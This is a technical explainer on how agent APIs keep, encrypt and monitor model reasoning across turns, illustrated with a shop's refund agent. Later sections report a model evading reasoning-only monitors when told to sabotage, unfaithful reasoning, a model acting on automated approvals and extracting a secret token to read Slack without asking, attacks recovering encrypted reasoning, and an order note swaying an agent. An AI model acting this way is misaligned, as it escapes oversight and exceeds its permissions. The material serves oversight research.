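| Drop reasoning after each response | The result, but not its plan | The list, but not the reasons for it |
| Keep reasoning within a turn | The result and its plan | The list, but not the reasons for it |
| Keep reasoning across turns | The result and its plan | The list and the reasons for it |

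With the first design, the agent can lose its plan partway through a turn, because the model begins each step without the reasoning from the step before. The other two designs differ only after the user sends another message.

### How providers pass reasoning back

OpenAI's Responses API returns the model's output as a list of items, such as messages, tool calls and reasoning items. The application can send a reasoning item back but can't read the reasoning in it. OpenAI's reasoning guide gives three ways to make earlier items available. The application can put the identifier of the last response in a field called `previous_response_id`, attach each response to a stored conversation, or resend the whole history. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, according to OpenAI's guide to conversation state, but that limit doesn't apply to stored conversations.

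The `reasoning.context` setting then controls how much of the available reasoning the model receives. With `current_turn`, it gets only the reasoning since the last user message. With `all_turns`, it also gets reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models use `all_turns` by default, and earlier models use `current_turn`. GPT-6.1 Sol also supports `all_turns`. To drop the old reasoning in turn two, the shop's harness could send:

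```json
{
  "model": "gpt-5.6-sol",
  "previous_response_id": "resp_turn_one",
  "reasoning": {"context": "current_turn"},
  "input": "The rule has changed. Refund only orders more than ten days late."
}
```

Each response shows which mode the model used. This doesn't prove that the model received any earlier reasoning, because `all_turns` has no effect if the request doesn't give the model access to earlier items. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, follows the first design and drops reasoning between calls (Coffey and Mital, 2025, *Why we built the Responses API*).

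Rules for keeping reasoning differ among open models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers to keep a gpt-oss model's reasoning while it calls tools and to drop it once the model has given a final answer. Fireworks, which hosts open models, lets developers keep reasoning either within a turn ("interleaved") or across turns ("preserved") for models such as Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8. For its MiMo models, Xiaomi requires applications to return the reasoning attached to every earlier message that contains a tool call. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* warns that missing reasoning can weaken instruction following and increase hallucinations, but gives no measurements.

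*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of four providers. Anthropic returns reasoning in thinking blocks, which the application has to send back during the current round of tool calls. According to the paper, Anthropic's server removes the blocks from older turns. Google's Gemini models attach encrypted thought signatures to their output. Google's API doesn't check for signatures from older turns, but Google warns that results may get worse without them.

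| Model | Between tool calls in one turn | In later turns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Kept if the application makes it available | Dropped by default |
| GPT-5.6 | Kept if the application makes it available | Kept by default |
| gpt-oss | Kept | Dropped after a final answer |
| Claude | The application must return it | Removed by the server |
| Gemini | The application returns signatures | Signatures not checked |
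| Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 on Fireworks | Kept unless disabled | Optional |
| MiMo | The application must return it | The application must return it for messages with tool calls |

The rows for Claude and Gemini rely on Li and colleagues, who don't specify the model versions. Defaults can change with a new model, as OpenAI's did, so developers should check the documentation for the exact model they use.

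### Faults in replaying the history

An application that manages its own history can lose the reasoning between two tool calls, often without causing an error. If a developer rebuilds each assistant message by hand and leaves out the reasoning field, the model on Fireworks continues without its earlier reasoning. In the shop, the agent might repeat lookups or start the list again. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open models, fixed such a fault in its chat software. According to the note on the change, *Preserve reasoning and replay tool history across turns*, models in the Kimi K2 and K3 family rely on their earlier reasoning in each round of tool calls and do worse without it. The fault is easier to notice with MiMo because Xiaomi's API rejects the request. Xiaomi lists Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI among the affected products.

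OpenAI's API can also reject a history with items missing. A reasoning item must be sent with the message or tool call that the model produced straight after it, and an application that filters the output can separate the two. The API can likewise reject a tool call sent without its reasoning item. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *About returnining 'reasoning item' when using function calling with reasoning models*, a developer describes getting this error even with `previous_response_id`. The error appears only on the next request, by which time the harness may already have run the tool call and, for example, issued a refund. If the harness then restarts the task, it needs to reuse the idempotency key it saved for that refund to avoid issuing a second one.

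An edited history is harder to detect. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API removes a reasoning item if the application has changed anything before it. For example, the shop might mask a customer's phone number in an old lookup result, or shorten the result to save space. The request still works, but the model loses all the reasoning after the edit. Appending new items doesn't cause this, nor does deleting whole items if the others are left unedited. A harness can therefore change the rules safely by adding a message at the end, as Codex does to keep its prompt cache.

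The API lists the reason for each removal in a field called `input_transformations`:

| Reason | How it could happen in the shop |
|---|---|
| `prefix_mismatch` | The harness shortens an old lookup result |
| `end_user_mismatch` | The harness sends a different user identifier, or leaves it out of one request |
| `model_mismatch` | The harness switches to another model family or a less capable model |
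| `organization_mismatch` | The harness reuses reasoning from another organization's account |
| `turn_boundary` | The reasoning is from an earlier turn and the harness uses `current_turn` |

OpenAI describes these removals as partly a safeguard against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The guide is inconsistent about switching models within a family. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as examples of models that can reuse each other's reasoning, but also lists a move to a less capable model in the same family as a reason for removal. A team that plans a task with Sol and finishes it with the cheaper Luna should check this field.

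The last fault affects a label called `phase`, which OpenAI recommends for long tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It marks each assistant message as either commentary or a final answer. For example, partway through refunding six orders, the agent might write "I've refunded four orders and will now do the rest". If the application drops the label when it resends the history, the model may treat this progress note as the final answer and stop before refunding the other two. Using `previous_response_id` avoids the problem because OpenAI then keeps the labels itself.

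### Measured gains and losses

OpenAI has published two figures for the benefit of returning reasoning. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) reports an improvement of about 3%, with the same prompt and set-up, on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on τ-bench through the Responses API than through Chat Completions, and attribute the whole gain to preserved reasoning.

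These tests compare keeping reasoning within a turn with dropping it after each response, because the models of 2025 didn't yet receive reasoning from earlier turns. The figures therefore don't measure the setting that GPT-5.6 introduced. OpenAI describes persisted reasoning in its GPT-5.6 guidance as a way to improve quality over several turns, but gives no figure.

Keeping reasoning also helps prompt caching, since removing it from the middle of the history means the new prompt no longer matches the earlier one. OpenAI found that switching from its older interface to the Responses API raised cache use from 40% to 80%. Coffey and Mital give the gain as "40–80% better", which may be a looser description of the same result.

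Few experiments directly compare keeping reasoning across turns with keeping it only within a turn. Li and colleagues made that comparison with eight open models on tasks of two to eight turns from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They always kept the tool calls, the results and the reasoning of the current turn. They either kept or deleted the reasoning of earlier turns, and ran each version with three random seeds.

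| Model | Success with earlier reasoning kept | Success with earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Deleting earlier reasoning severely harmed two models, made little difference to four and slightly helped the other two. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the three largest models are the worst affected one and two of the least affected. Baichuan-M2-32B's collapse seems too complete to come from missing facts, because the tool results were still in its history. In one example, the model made a single tool call and then stopped. It may never have learned to work from a history without its reasoning, though the experiment can't confirm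 this. Some entries in the paper's reference list are unfinished placeholders, which is another reason to treat the result as preliminary.

Success rates don't measure extra work. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 calls with its earlier reasoning and 410 without it, and succeeded both times. When the researchers deleted only the first 40% of R1-Distill-14B's reasoning history, the share of sessions in which it made the same call at least twice rose from 16.8% to 66.4%. If the repeated call were a refund without an idempotency key, the customer could be paid more than once.

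On the same leaderboard, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that keeping the reasoning history improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3–5%, whereas Li and colleagues found no gain for Qwen3-8B. The set-ups differed, and changing the random seed alone moved scores on multi-turn tasks by up to about 3%. Sending earlier turns as separate messages, rather than as one long user message, had a larger effect than keeping the reasoning, raising scores by 6–8%.

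In conversations without tools, keeping reasoning from earlier turns may slightly worsen results. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash in four settings that included persuasion and bargaining. When the model kept its reasoning across turns, its average result improved in bargaining and fell in the other three settings. Keeping the reasoning also didn't reliably reduce new reasoning, which became shorter in two settings and longer in the other two.

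Agents can also do without much of their earlier reasoning during a long task. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a second model scored each block of reasoning by how predictable its text was. After each step, the harness removed the most predictable 80% of the blocks but kept every tool call and result. On 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use, DeepSeek V4 Flash used 25.5% fewer input tokens, and its average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718.

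The same researchers found that when a plan or conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later reworked, extended or replaced its reasoning in 67.3% of cases. Once the agent had put the conclusion somewhere else, such as a file or tool output, the figure fell to 36.2%. The shop's agent could likewise save each order's delay and the reason for its decision in a table. It would then have what it needs in turn two even if the harness doesn't keep its reasoning.

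How the harness removes reasoning may matter too. In *Think or Remember* (2026), replacing a small model's earlier reasoning with empty blocks cut its new reasoning from a median of 380 tokens per call to one. The model may have been copying the pattern in its history. When a developer turns on preserved thinking, Qwen's official template adds similar empty blocks to earlier turns that have no reasoning. A developer who turns it on partway through a conversation should therefore check that the model still reasons.

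A team can compare the two settings on its own tasks, but a test with few tasks will miss a small gain. With 200 tasks under each setting and a success rate near 40%, Li and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 9.6 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,050 tasks under each setting.

### When an early assumption survives a correction

In the earlier example, the agent called six orders late and the employee replied "Refund them". If the employee instead writes that the shop now refunds only orders more than ten days late, two of the ten orders qualify. With `all_turns`, the model still has its earlier reasoning that late means more than five days and that order 4417 therefore qualifies. It also has the employee's correction and all the delivery dates, which is enough to choose the right two. If it reuses its old list, it will make four wrong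 refunds.

Models often rely too heavily on early guesses. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving the instructions either all at once or over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn version. The models often made assumptions early, tried to give a final answer too soon and failed to recover.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but attribute it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. The shop's case fits that explanation, since the employee never defined "late". The agent could have prevented the problem by asking what it meant in the first turn.

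A clear correction doesn't always undo a model's earlier assumption. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 models short writing, planning and coding tasks with an ambiguous request and a later clarification. In one example, a user asks for help with a memo for a "review". The model assumes a board meeting, and the user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failure. The model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation.

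The researchers gave the models equivalent information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. Answers to coding tasks retained the most from the wrong interpretation, probably because an early assumption can shape the whole structure of a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, including its own, so the exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

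These tests show that assumptions can persist, but they don't separate the effect of old reasoning from that of old answers. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, came closer to separating them. They gave two small Qwen models a file system in which some files were locked, and each model had to move only the unlocked ones. During the task, announcements reported that a file's lock had changed without giving its new state, so the model had to work that out from the history.

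Reasoning before each command reduced rule-breaking far more than keeping earlier reasoning did. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it didn't reason first, and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it did. Also keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by only 0.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

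The researchers then took cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and they announced a change that locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning again, it tried to move the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with the note in its context and in 10 without it. When it did reason again, it still made the mistake in 21 of 75 cases with the note present. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent reasoning written for a slightly different history. The agent acted on that reasoning even when it contradicted the real history.

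In this test, the notes were part of the agent's visible replies, not its hidden reasoning. Similarly, in the shop example, switching to `current_turn` removes the agent's reasoning about five days, but its reply listing order 4417 as late stays in the history and can still be a source of the old assumption.

OpenAI advises developers to use `all_turns` when a task's goals, assumptions and priorities stay the same, and `current_turn` when the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. `all_turns` suits "Refund them", because the agent can reuse the reasons it has already worked out, while `current_turn` is a better fit for the change to ten days. This advice is consistent with the evidence on stale assumptions, but nobody has published a direct test of it on GPT-5.6.

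The choice is less clear when only part of the reasoning is out of date. Suppose the agent also worked out in turn one that the promised date for order 4420 was wrong because of a public holiday. The new rule doesn't affect that conclusion, but `current_turn` drops it along with the five-day rule. Unless the agent had saved the conclusion in a table, it would have to work it out again.

The harness also needs a signal that the goal has changed, because the employee knows this but the setting is in the developer's code. The shop could add a "start from the new instructions" button that switches the next request to `current_turn`. If the harness returns to `all_turns` in turn three, however, the five-day reasoning should become available again, because, as OpenAI describes the setting, the API withholds the old items but keeps them in the stored history. Starting a new conversation with the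 ten-day rule and the order data avoids this and also removes the old list.

The wording of the correction can help as well. Lin and colleagues found that explicitly cancelling the earlier interpretation left fewer traces of it. The employee could write "Ignore the earlier list. Check all ten delivery dates again and refund only orders more than ten days late." When Qwen3-8B reasoned in Mouseli and Moayedi's test, numbering the announcements reduced its mistakes after a file became locked, from 26 to 13 out of 75. A harness could similarly label the rule with the turn in which it took effect. The code that issues refunds should also enforce the ten-day minimum, so that the payment fails if the model uses the old list.

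The shop can test for stale assumptions with matched pairs of tasks, a design that *AGIBenchmark* (2026) uses. In one version, the agent has the ten-day rule from the start, while in the other it starts with five days and gets the correction later. Both should end with the same two refunds. Running each version with `all_turns` and `current_turn` would show whether the old reasoning causes the errors or whether the visible list is enough to cause them.

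### How compaction loses a restriction

Keeping reasoning from earlier turns also fills the context window sooner. OpenAI's models can generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. If each turn leaves 5,000 reasoning tokens, the eleventh turn begins with 50,000. The harness then has to compact the history earlier, and compaction can discard something the user still needs.

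Suppose the employee begins by writing "Ask me before refunding anything over $200." Later, the agent asks about a $240 refund and the employee approves it. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces it with this summary: "The agent is refunding late orders. It has completed 23, including a $240 refund that the employee approved." The summary is accurate but leaves out the rule. When the agent reaches a $310 order, it no longer has the instruction to ask, and it may take the earlier approval as a sign that large refunds are fine.

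A summary can also turn a guess into a fact. The agent may have reasoned that "late" probably means over five days and planned to check. If the summary leaves out the "probably" and the plan, the model has no reason to check with the user. Lin and colleagues describe this in terms of probability. Two interpretations may be about equally likely before the summary, but afterwards one looks much more likely, although the user hasn't provided any new information.

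They propose keeping track of whether each assumption is tentative, confirmed, unresolved or no longer valid. The shop's harness could store a short record outside the history and insert it again after each compaction:

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before refunding anything over $200 | Employee, turn one | In force |
| Late means over five days | Agent's assumption, turn one | Replaced |
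| Late means over ten days | Employee, turn two | In force |
| The promised date for order 4420 was wrong | Agent, from courier data | Confirmed |

The record should keep the employee's exact words, because a paraphrase might turn "ask before refunding" into "be careful with refunds". A model writing the record can still miss a restriction, so the employee should be able to see and correct the record.

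Some instructions can disappear even without compaction. When an application continues a conversation with `previous_response_id`, a developer message from the original input stays in the history, but text in the API's separate `instructions` field applies only to the request that includes it. If the shop puts its $200 rule in that field and sends it only once, the next request won't include it. The field is useful for temporary guidance but risky for a lasting restriction.

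A developer can change how much the model reasons, or the format of its output, partway through a conversation. If the developer explicitly triggers compaction, OpenAI requires the application to send the changed settings again before the next user message. If compaction is automatic, the API restores them. Neither method restores a restriction that appeared only in a user's message if the summary left it out.

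There is little direct evidence on how often compaction loses a user's restriction. Lin and colleagues tested a related problem, whether summaries preserve uncertainty. A shop can measure its own rate by giving the agent the $200 rule, forcing a compaction and then presenting a $310 refund. It should repeat the test after several compactions, since each summary may be based on the one before it. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping the rule and the losses are independent, the rule has about an 82% chance of surviving ten compactions.

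## Who can read and check the carried-over reasoning

A shop whose agent runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models may store hundreds of reasoning items and send them back with later requests. The text inside them can affect which customers get refunds, but only the provider can read it. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the developer may have stored the item in which the mistake began but can't read it to find the mistake.

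This applies to recent Claude models as well as GPT-5.6. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models in both lines keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. The removal that Li and colleagues reported for Claude happens only with older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Why developers store text they can't read

OpenAI says it shows reasoning only in summary for safety reasons. Anthropic's main concern is distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that such a model can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks.

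A provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains why it often sends an encrypted copy to the customer instead. As Green (2026) describes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, many applications carry the conversation history themselves, and the provider keeps nothing between requests. The reasoning then makes a round trip:

1. The model generates reasoning, and the provider encrypts it with a key that only the provider has.
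2. The harness stores the encrypted item with the rest of the history.
3. The harness sends the item back with the next request.
4. The provider checks the item, decrypts it and puts the text in front of the model.

According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers need encrypted reasoning items if they have turned off storage or if their organization has zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't keep the content of its requests. Developers once had to request these items, but the Responses API now returns them by default, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*.

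### What the integrity checks guarantee

Green spent a weekend testing how OpenAI and Anthropic protect these items. If he changed any of the encrypted data, he got an error when he sent it back. But both companies accepted unmodified items out of order, in a different session, and even from a different account. He inferred that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

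The check therefore showed that the provider had created an item and that nobody had altered it, but not that the item belonged to the conversation. Green warned developers of chat applications to prevent outsiders from inserting their own reasoning items. He also found that the length of the reasoning could leak information about its content, even when the reasoning is encrypted.

Green reported his results to both companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

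*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) reports attacks that recovered encrypted reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in plain text. All three companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks afterwards.

Anthropic has since limited where carried-over reasoning can be reused, though its explanation doesn't mention the paper. On Claude Fable 5.2, the API checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before a reasoning item haven't changed. If they have, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the affected items. A separate check drops reasoning that came from an unlinked account, without returning an error. Several other recent models have one or both checks, in some cases only for accounts created since 31 August 2026.

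None of these checks tests whether the reasoning is correct. Suppose a customer's order note persuades the agent that the shop owes a full refund, and the agent includes that conclusion in its reasoning. The provider created the reasoning item, nobody altered it, and it belongs to the conversation, so it passes every check.

### What each party sees

| | OpenAI's hosted models | Claude | Open-weight model |
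|---|---|---|---|
| Company running the model | Full reasoning | Full reasoning | Full reasoning |
| Developer | Summary on request, and a token count | Summary or an empty field | Full reasoning |
| Employee using the agent | What the developer displays | What the developer displays | What the developer displays |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. A company that runs gpt-oss on its own computers can read all the reasoning. If it uses a host such as Fireworks instead, it receives the reasoning as ordinary text, and the host can read it too.

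AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. On the newest models, the summary is off by default. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that he looked for the reasoning in his session logs and found a 600-character signature but no reasoning text.

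When a developer turns summaries on, a different model writes them. Anthropic states that they preserve the key ideas, but Panfilov and colleagues found what they call a considerable number of unfaithful summaries. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved a geometry problem from a mathematics competition. The summary describes a methodical solution, but in the recovered reasoning the model identifies the problem as a known one and gives the correct answer before trying to solve it. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens, and they had no original text to check their recovered version against.

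Anthropic also offers progress updates, which are short notes for the person watching the agent. In the shop, one might be "Order 4417 arrived six days late. Issuing the refund." An employee could spot an outdated rule from such a note, but the model may skip any update, and it writes fewer in long chains of tool calls.

### Tracing a wrong refund

Suppose the agent refunds order 4417 after the shop has switched to the ten-day rule. In the previous turn, the agent had applied the five-day rule and had also read an order note with a demand for a refund. Either the old rule or the note could have caused the refund. The log contains the lookup, the note, the new rule and the payment, but not the agent's reasons.

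The developer can look for the cause by rerunning the turn in a test copy of the shop's system. The obvious experiment is to delete the note and see whether the mistake disappears. On models that check the history, however, this edit also removes the reasoning that came after the note, or causes an error. The test would then change two things at once. Three versions of the test separate them:

| Order note | Reasoning from the previous turn | What the version tests |
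|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | How often the mistake recurs |
| Kept | Removed | Whether the old reasoning contributes |
| Removed | Removed | Whether the note contributes on its own |

Even if the developer runs each version many times, the test can miss a cause that involves the note and the reasoning together. With an open-weight model, the developer could also delete the note and keep the reasoning, or read the reasoning first to decide what to test.

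Developers also can't remove a bad assumption precisely. The `reasoning.context` setting drops whole turns, and even a single item may combine the five-day rule with a conclusion that still holds, such as the corrected date for order 4420. The developer can't remove one and keep the other, or tell which item contains either. Anthropic doesn't let developers edit, reorder or partly drop the reasoning in the latest assistant message. They can leave out reasoning from older turns when no tools are involved, but they can't drop an item between two that they keep.

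The operator of an open-weight model can delete the sentence about five days, but also has to find and remove any later conclusions that depend on it.

Encrypted items are also poor audit records, because the shop can't search them or check what they contain. A useful log would record the rule in force, the data the agent received, each tool call and its result, and who approved the call. The developer can also add an argument to `issue_refund` for the agent's reason. Every refund then has a readable explanation, though the stated reason may not be the real one.

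Encrypted items can hold private data too. Panfilov and colleagues examined 6,708 agent sessions that people had published online and found sensitive information in the reasoning of 4.9% of them. Of the 704 sensitive details they recovered from sessions with real users rather than benchmarks, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some users may have removed these details from the visible text before sharing it. Asking an agent to remove private details from a session could also put them in its reasoning, because the agent repeated them there while working out what to remove.

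The shop should therefore delete reasoning items from any log it shares. If a customer asks the shop to erase an address, masking it in the visible text may leave another copy in the encrypted part.

### Would readable reasoning show the real cause?

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's action. It is monitorable if a person or another model can use it to work out what the agent did or intended. Reasoning can be readable without being either. For example, an agent might write that order 4417 qualifies because of the delivery date when the customer's note was the deciding factor.

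The GPT-6 Astra system card reports tests of both properties. OpenAI used tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, in which one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. Some tests change the task slightly, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must say whether the change influenced the first model's answer. In others, the monitor must say which steps the first model took or whether it cheated.

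The score rewards monitors that catch what they should without raising false alarms. It multiplies two rates:

score = (share of real cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally helped. Astra's reasoning was less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. It often left out the evidence the monitor needed and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length.

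In a few tests, the gap didn't close. In one test on health questions, a change involving a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, which is direct evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor reading only the answers did better with Astra.

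OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning when instructed, for example, to avoid certain words. The table covers reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so it evidently didn't need written reasoning to find the answer. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks without reasoning than earlier models could. Deciding whether six days is more than ten is a very short task, so an agent could get it wrong without leaving any trace in its reasoning.

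When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems and hide the attempt, the model was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. A specialized monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion is mostly a risk in tasks that need little reasoning.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalize the content of Astra's reasoning, and that architectural changes didn't cause the greater control. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that a new technique called recurrent depth is probably related to the loss of monitorability. Transformer reports that OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak is "deeply worried" by the trend and sees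 no good substitute for this kind of monitoring.

Reasoning can still reveal things that actions don't. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and Astra often asked for permission before acting. In some runs, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even though it had identified them as automated in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, an investigator might have concluded that Astra had mistaken the replies for approval.

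### OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI can read the full reasoning, so it can check for problems that a developer can't see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and that this takes significant computing resources. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says the monitoring system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes.

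What happens after a warning depends on how the application sends its requests:

| Type of request | Monitored? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, a WebSocket connection or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No, but it can send alerts |
| Chat Completions | No | No |

Persisted reasoning aids control by helping OpenAI recognize that a new request continues a flagged conversation. The lack of coverage for Chat Completions matters little for Astra agents, because OpenAI requires the Responses API when Astra calls tools.

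The monitoring is asynchronous, so the agent doesn't wait for the review. Suppose the shop's agent starts sending customers' addresses to an outside service. It might finish three transfers before the monitor flags the first. OpenAI then blocks the next request with an error but doesn't reverse the transfers. The harness should stop all further actions in that conversation and shouldn't retry automatically. An employee then has to compare what the agent did with what they asked for. OpenAI provides no general way to resume the conversation.

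A developer can also subscribe to alerts. Each notification contains only an identifier, which the application uses to fetch the details. These may include a category of concern, but never a transcript. The category can be missing, including for customers with zero data retention. Those customers would then have an unexplained alert and reasoning they can't read. A field called `request_paused` shows that OpenAI registered a block, but the agent may still be running. OpenAI warns that the alerts aren't a complete audit history and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

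An ordinary wrong refund may never trigger an alert. A $38 payment made under an outdated rule isn't destructive like deleting a database, and it looks much like a correct payment, so the shop still needs the ten-day check in its own code.

In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious problems in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%), compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The lower count is encouraging, but if Astra also reveals less of its misbehaviour, the monitor may have missed more of it.

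### Should providers disclose the reasoning?

The strongest argument for keeping reasoning hidden is that it is valuable to competitors. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model was trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, with and without an approximate reconstruction of its reasoning. The small model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test when trained with the reconstruction and 68.4% without it. The real reasoning might help a competitor even more. But the reconstruction was made using OpenAI's published summaries, so competitors can already get some of this benefit from summaries.

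Hidden reasoning can also contain harmful information that the model leaves out of its answer. A provider could train the model to keep its reasoning harmless, but the model might learn to conceal its intentions instead, which would make the reasoning less useful to monitors. Keeping the reasoning private lets the provider avoid pressure to train it this way.

Customers can't see how the model used their data or check a shared session for instructions hidden in its reasoning. Outside evaluators also depend on what the provider chooses to show them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. It compared the result with GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues argue that letting many more people read the reasoning would improve oversight.

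Providers could also delete reasoning after each turn. This would limit the privacy risk, but the agent would lose its earlier conclusions, and developers still couldn't read them.

Providers could disclose reasoning for only some models or customers. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models, whose reasoning is presumably worth less to competitors. Some customers may already have access, since McCanna reports that Anthropic provides Claude's full reasoning under an enterprise agreement. Such access would help a shop investigate a wrong refund, but the shop would still need to rerun the task to test whether the reason the agent gave was the real one.

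## How a message reaches an agent that is already working

An employee who can't read the agent's reasoning can still watch its progress notes and tool calls. If one looks wrong, the employee may want to correct the agent before it finishes the ten refunds. But a model works only from the text in its current request, so a new message has no effect until the harness or the provider adds it to the model's input, and the agent can act in the meantime.

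### Steering, queueing, cancelling and working in parallel

| What the employee wants | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Change the current work | "Include the delivery charge from now on" | Steering: add the message during the turn |
| Add work for later | "Then list the refunds by courier" | Queueing: hold the message until the turn ends |
| Drop the current work | "That was the wrong list. Use this one" | Cancel the turn and start another |
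| Start separate work | "Find out why the courier was late" | Run a second conversation in parallel |

GitHub's guide to its Copilot SDK, a package for building on the company's coding agent, recommends steering for corrections and queueing for extra tasks. It suggests cancelling and starting again when the direction changes a lot, and warns that several steering messages in quick succession can worsen the agent's work. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, pressing Escape while a steering message is waiting cancels the current operation and sends the message as a new prompt, according to Kiro's *Queue steering*.

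OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* lets a developer run up to 16 responses at once over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time. A new conversation can branch off from a completed response and inherit its context while the original continues. In the shop, if the employee starts a branch after six refunds to investigate the courier, both branches have the instruction to refund ten orders and a history showing six refunds, so both could refund order 7. The harness should leave `issue_refund` out of the second branch's tools or make both branches use the same idempotency keys.

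### Where a message can enter

Suppose the agent is about to refund the seventh order on the list, which the employee calls order 7.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The model starts reasoning about order 7 |
| 3 s | It finishes reasoning and starts writing a call to `issue_refund` |
| 4 s | The call is complete, and the harness sends it to the payment system |
| 6 s | The payment system sends the customer $45 |
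| 10 s | The confirmation reaches the harness, which returns it to the model |

At 1 second, the employee sends "Do not refund order 7." When the model sees this depends on where the system allows a message to enter:

- **Inside the reasoning.** The provider could stop the model immediately and restart it with the message added, so the model would see it at about 1 second. However, this would leave unfinished reasoning in the history, or half a tool call if the message came a little later. Vectara's *Multi-client steering*, the guide to a platform for building agents, rules out adding a message in the middle of a partial response.
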